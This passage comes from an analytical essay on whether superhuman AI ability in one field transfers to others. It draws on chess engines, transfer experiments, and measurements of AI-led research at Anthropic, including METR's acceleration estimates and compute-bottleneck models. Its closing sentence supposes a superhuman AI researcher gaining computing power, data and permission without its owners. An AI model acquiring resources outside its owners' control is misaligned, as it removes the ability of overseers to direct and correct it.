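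They also argue that tasks trained together can compete for a network's limited capacity or require conflicting changes to its weights, so that learning one task worsens performance on another (negative transfer). They therefore expect a system that uses all its capacity for one task to beat a system that divides it among many. They cite AlphaFold, a program designed to predict the shapes of proteins, and doubt that an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry could match a specialist at either task.

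A general program can be superhuman without beating a specialized one. Suppose the best humans score 60 on some task, a specialized program scores 95 and a general one scores 85. The general program is worse than the specialized one but still far better than any person. The loss in performance from generality matters only if it pushes the score below 60. In the 2025 experiments that mixed six domains, the loss was small.

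Goldfeder and colleagues also count a model as specialized if it sends each query to a different subset of its weights. One system could then contain a superhuman specialist for every field. Bostrom would call that system a superintelligence, so the disagreement here is largely about what "general" means.

They instead propose something close to fast learning. A "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would judge it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They hope to get this speed from systems that learn from unlabelled data and build internal models of how the world works, and they do not claim that mastering one field would produce it.

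### Chess and Go engines

Chess and Go programs are the best-known examples of superhuman skill that did not spread. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, a game that had seemed to require intuition, but it could only play Go. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, shogi and Go, but it had to learn each game from scratch with a separate network.

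These programs did not meet the other conditions of the three arguments either. A chess engine has no way to read a contract or write a reply, so it cannot negotiate even if it shares some planning ability with a negotiator. It also cannot hire anyone or run an experiment, because it can only make moves in a game.

The usual reply, which is fair, is that nobody trained these programs on broad data. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar observation about Deep Blue, which by design lacked the data and the architecture to succeed in other domains. People who believe in a common core of intelligence and people who don't would both expect a program that has met only chess positions to be useless at law, so its uselessness there gives little reason to prefer either view.

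But the reply also narrows the claim. If ability spreads only in systems that have already trained on broad data, then superhuman skill in one field is not enough, and the broad data may explain most of the ability in other fields. A language model that writes well about both chess and law probably learned about law from legal texts. The remaining claim is that making such a model superhuman in one field would make it superhuman in others.

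Goldfeder and colleagues point out that playing chess better than Carlsen is not a hard problem for a computer, even though it is out of reach for people, and arithmetic is similar. A superhuman score is therefore a sign of wider ability only if there is no easy, narrow way to get it. Humans are poor judges of which tasks have such a method, and before 1997 many people thought that chess had none.

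Experiments on broadly trained models come closer to testing the remaining claim. Extra training in mathematics raised scores in some other subjects and lowered them in others, depending on the training method and the starting model. These models were well below the best human mathematicians, so the experiments do not show what happens beyond that level. Claude Fable 5 may be a better guide. It is excellent at coding but has failed at simple visual puzzles, so shared ability evidently has limits even in a leading model. However, these failures do not show how well ability transfers between two text-based subjects.

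### Fast learning and the image experiments

The work on frozen GPT-2 is weak evidence, and mainly about fast learning, though it is sometimes read as a sign that ability spreads on its own. The network needed tens of thousands of labelled photographs, and pretraining on text usually added a few points to its accuracy, which was still far from superhuman. GPT-2 was not superhuman at language either, so the experiments did not test whether superhuman ability in one domain leads to superhuman ability in another.

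These results support the premise that training in one field can reduce the data needed in another. The support is stronger when the fields overlap, as English and Python do, but even there the advantage of training on English first shrank quickly as the amount of Python training data grew.

This pattern weakens the argument that superhuman ability in one domain would spread to others. A head start helps most in the early stages of learning, and surpassing the best humans usually requires going well past those stages. By then, the system may have trained on so much data from the new field that its earlier training hardly matters. For example, a system with superhuman ability in mathematics might learn the basics of negotiation quickly but still need as many practice negotiations as any other system to become the best in the world.

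Another difficulty is getting enough training examples. A program can check a proof immediately, but a negotiator may not know for years whether a contract was a good one, and the other side will not repeat the negotiation a million times. Simulated opponents would help if they behaved enough like real ones, but building them already requires a good model of how people negotiate.

Very capable models might learn differently. A person who has mastered one science often learns another by reading a textbook and thinking, not by seeing thousands of labelled examples. A model that could do this reliably would need far fewer examples than the image experiments suggest. Models had trouble learning Epoch AI's board game, which is some evidence against this possibility, but a board game is only one kind of test.

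### AI research as the skill that produces others

Instrumental use has the most direct evidence, because AI companies now measure how much of their research is done by AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as the point where an AI system can design and develop its own successor without human help. The company wrote that it had not reached this point and that reaching it was not inevitable.

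Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" was 26 percent in August 2026, up from below 1 percent in February. Reuters reported the estimate that September in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and Claude worked under human supervision.

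Claude's effect on the pace of research depends on more than its 26 percent share of the work. If Claude did that share instantly, had no effect on the rest, and all the work had to happen in sequence, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if it leads mostly the less important tasks.

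Deciding what to try next is one of the harder parts of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. It reports that Claude "matched" the human's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. This wording leaves it unclear whether the figures count the cases where Claude chose better, which would mean its judgment was already superior to the researchers' at such moments, or the cases where it agreed with them, which would show only that its judgment had become more like theirs.

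METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

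METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. According to Globaia's summary of the assessment, most of the effect came from AI helping human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

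### Slow experiments

Researchers still have to test their ideas, and tests need computing power. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that faster coding mostly moves the delay to clusters, electricity and clean data. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research that makes this more precise:

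speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for research)^0.45

With the computing power fixed, extra labour has the following effect.

| Research labour multiplied by | Software progress multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 7.6 |

The exponents are rough, and experts disagree about the size of the effect. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a roughly 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that speeding up researchers' work five-fold would be enough. O'Shei mentions that staff have informally reported a twelve-fold gain. If those reports are accurate, METR's estimate of a doubling fits neither figure well, but people often overestimate how much a tool helps them.

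Tadepalli argues that METR gave AI too much credit. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more computing power to test their extra ideas. In the formula, progress also doubles if labour grows 1.9-fold and computing power for research grows 2.2-fold, and each then accounts for half of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share was below 50 percent. That figure depends partly on how the gain is attributed, since one could also credit AI with the computing power that the company bought because of it. Either way, the system would need the extra computing power for its ability to spread to other domains.

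The largest disagreement is about whether the gains compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if they do, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Under the formula, this depends on how much more research each doubling of a model's ability takes than the last. Suppose each doubling also doubles the research labour available, while computing power stays fixed. Research then goes 1.46 times as fast after each doubling. If every doubling takes the same amount of research, the second takes 68 percent as long as the first and the third 47 percent, so progress keeps speeding up. If every doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, the second takes 1.37 times as long as the first and the third 1.87 times, so progress slows down.

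The result depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one participant estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of a thousand or more between 1800 and 2000, and blamed the way science is organized. Others thought that earlier scientists had simply made the easy discoveries. A researcher on graphene, a form of carbon one atom thick, recalled that the first prize-winning experiment was quite simple, while a publishable one a few years later was extremely hard. Neither account shows how AI research will go, but both are reasons not to assume that each doubling will take the same effort. In the short term, little may slow AI research down. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

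### From better AI research to other fields

Faster AI research does not by itself make a model good at negotiation. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Lorica notes that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex work. A system skilled at AI research would still have to design a training method that works for negotiation, which requires examples and reliable feedback. Better methods may reduce the number of examples needed, but they cannot shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years or reveal early how a contract will turn out.

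Even if abilities aren't shared across fields, an AI could use its skill in one field to develop skill in others. Suppose Hanson was right and every field requires its own large body of content. Developers already produce such content by paying people to write training tasks and grade the answers in one subject after another. An AI that was very good at AI research could take over much of that work and make it cheap enough to cover fields that aren't currently worth the cost. Models could then become superhuman in many fields one at a time, with hardly any transfer between them.

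The system would still need computing power, data and permission, and companies control all three at present. Claude does research at Anthropic on machines the company allocates, toward goals its staff choose. A superhuman AI researcher in the same position would spread its ability to the fields its owners wanted it to work on, unless it could get those resources without them.
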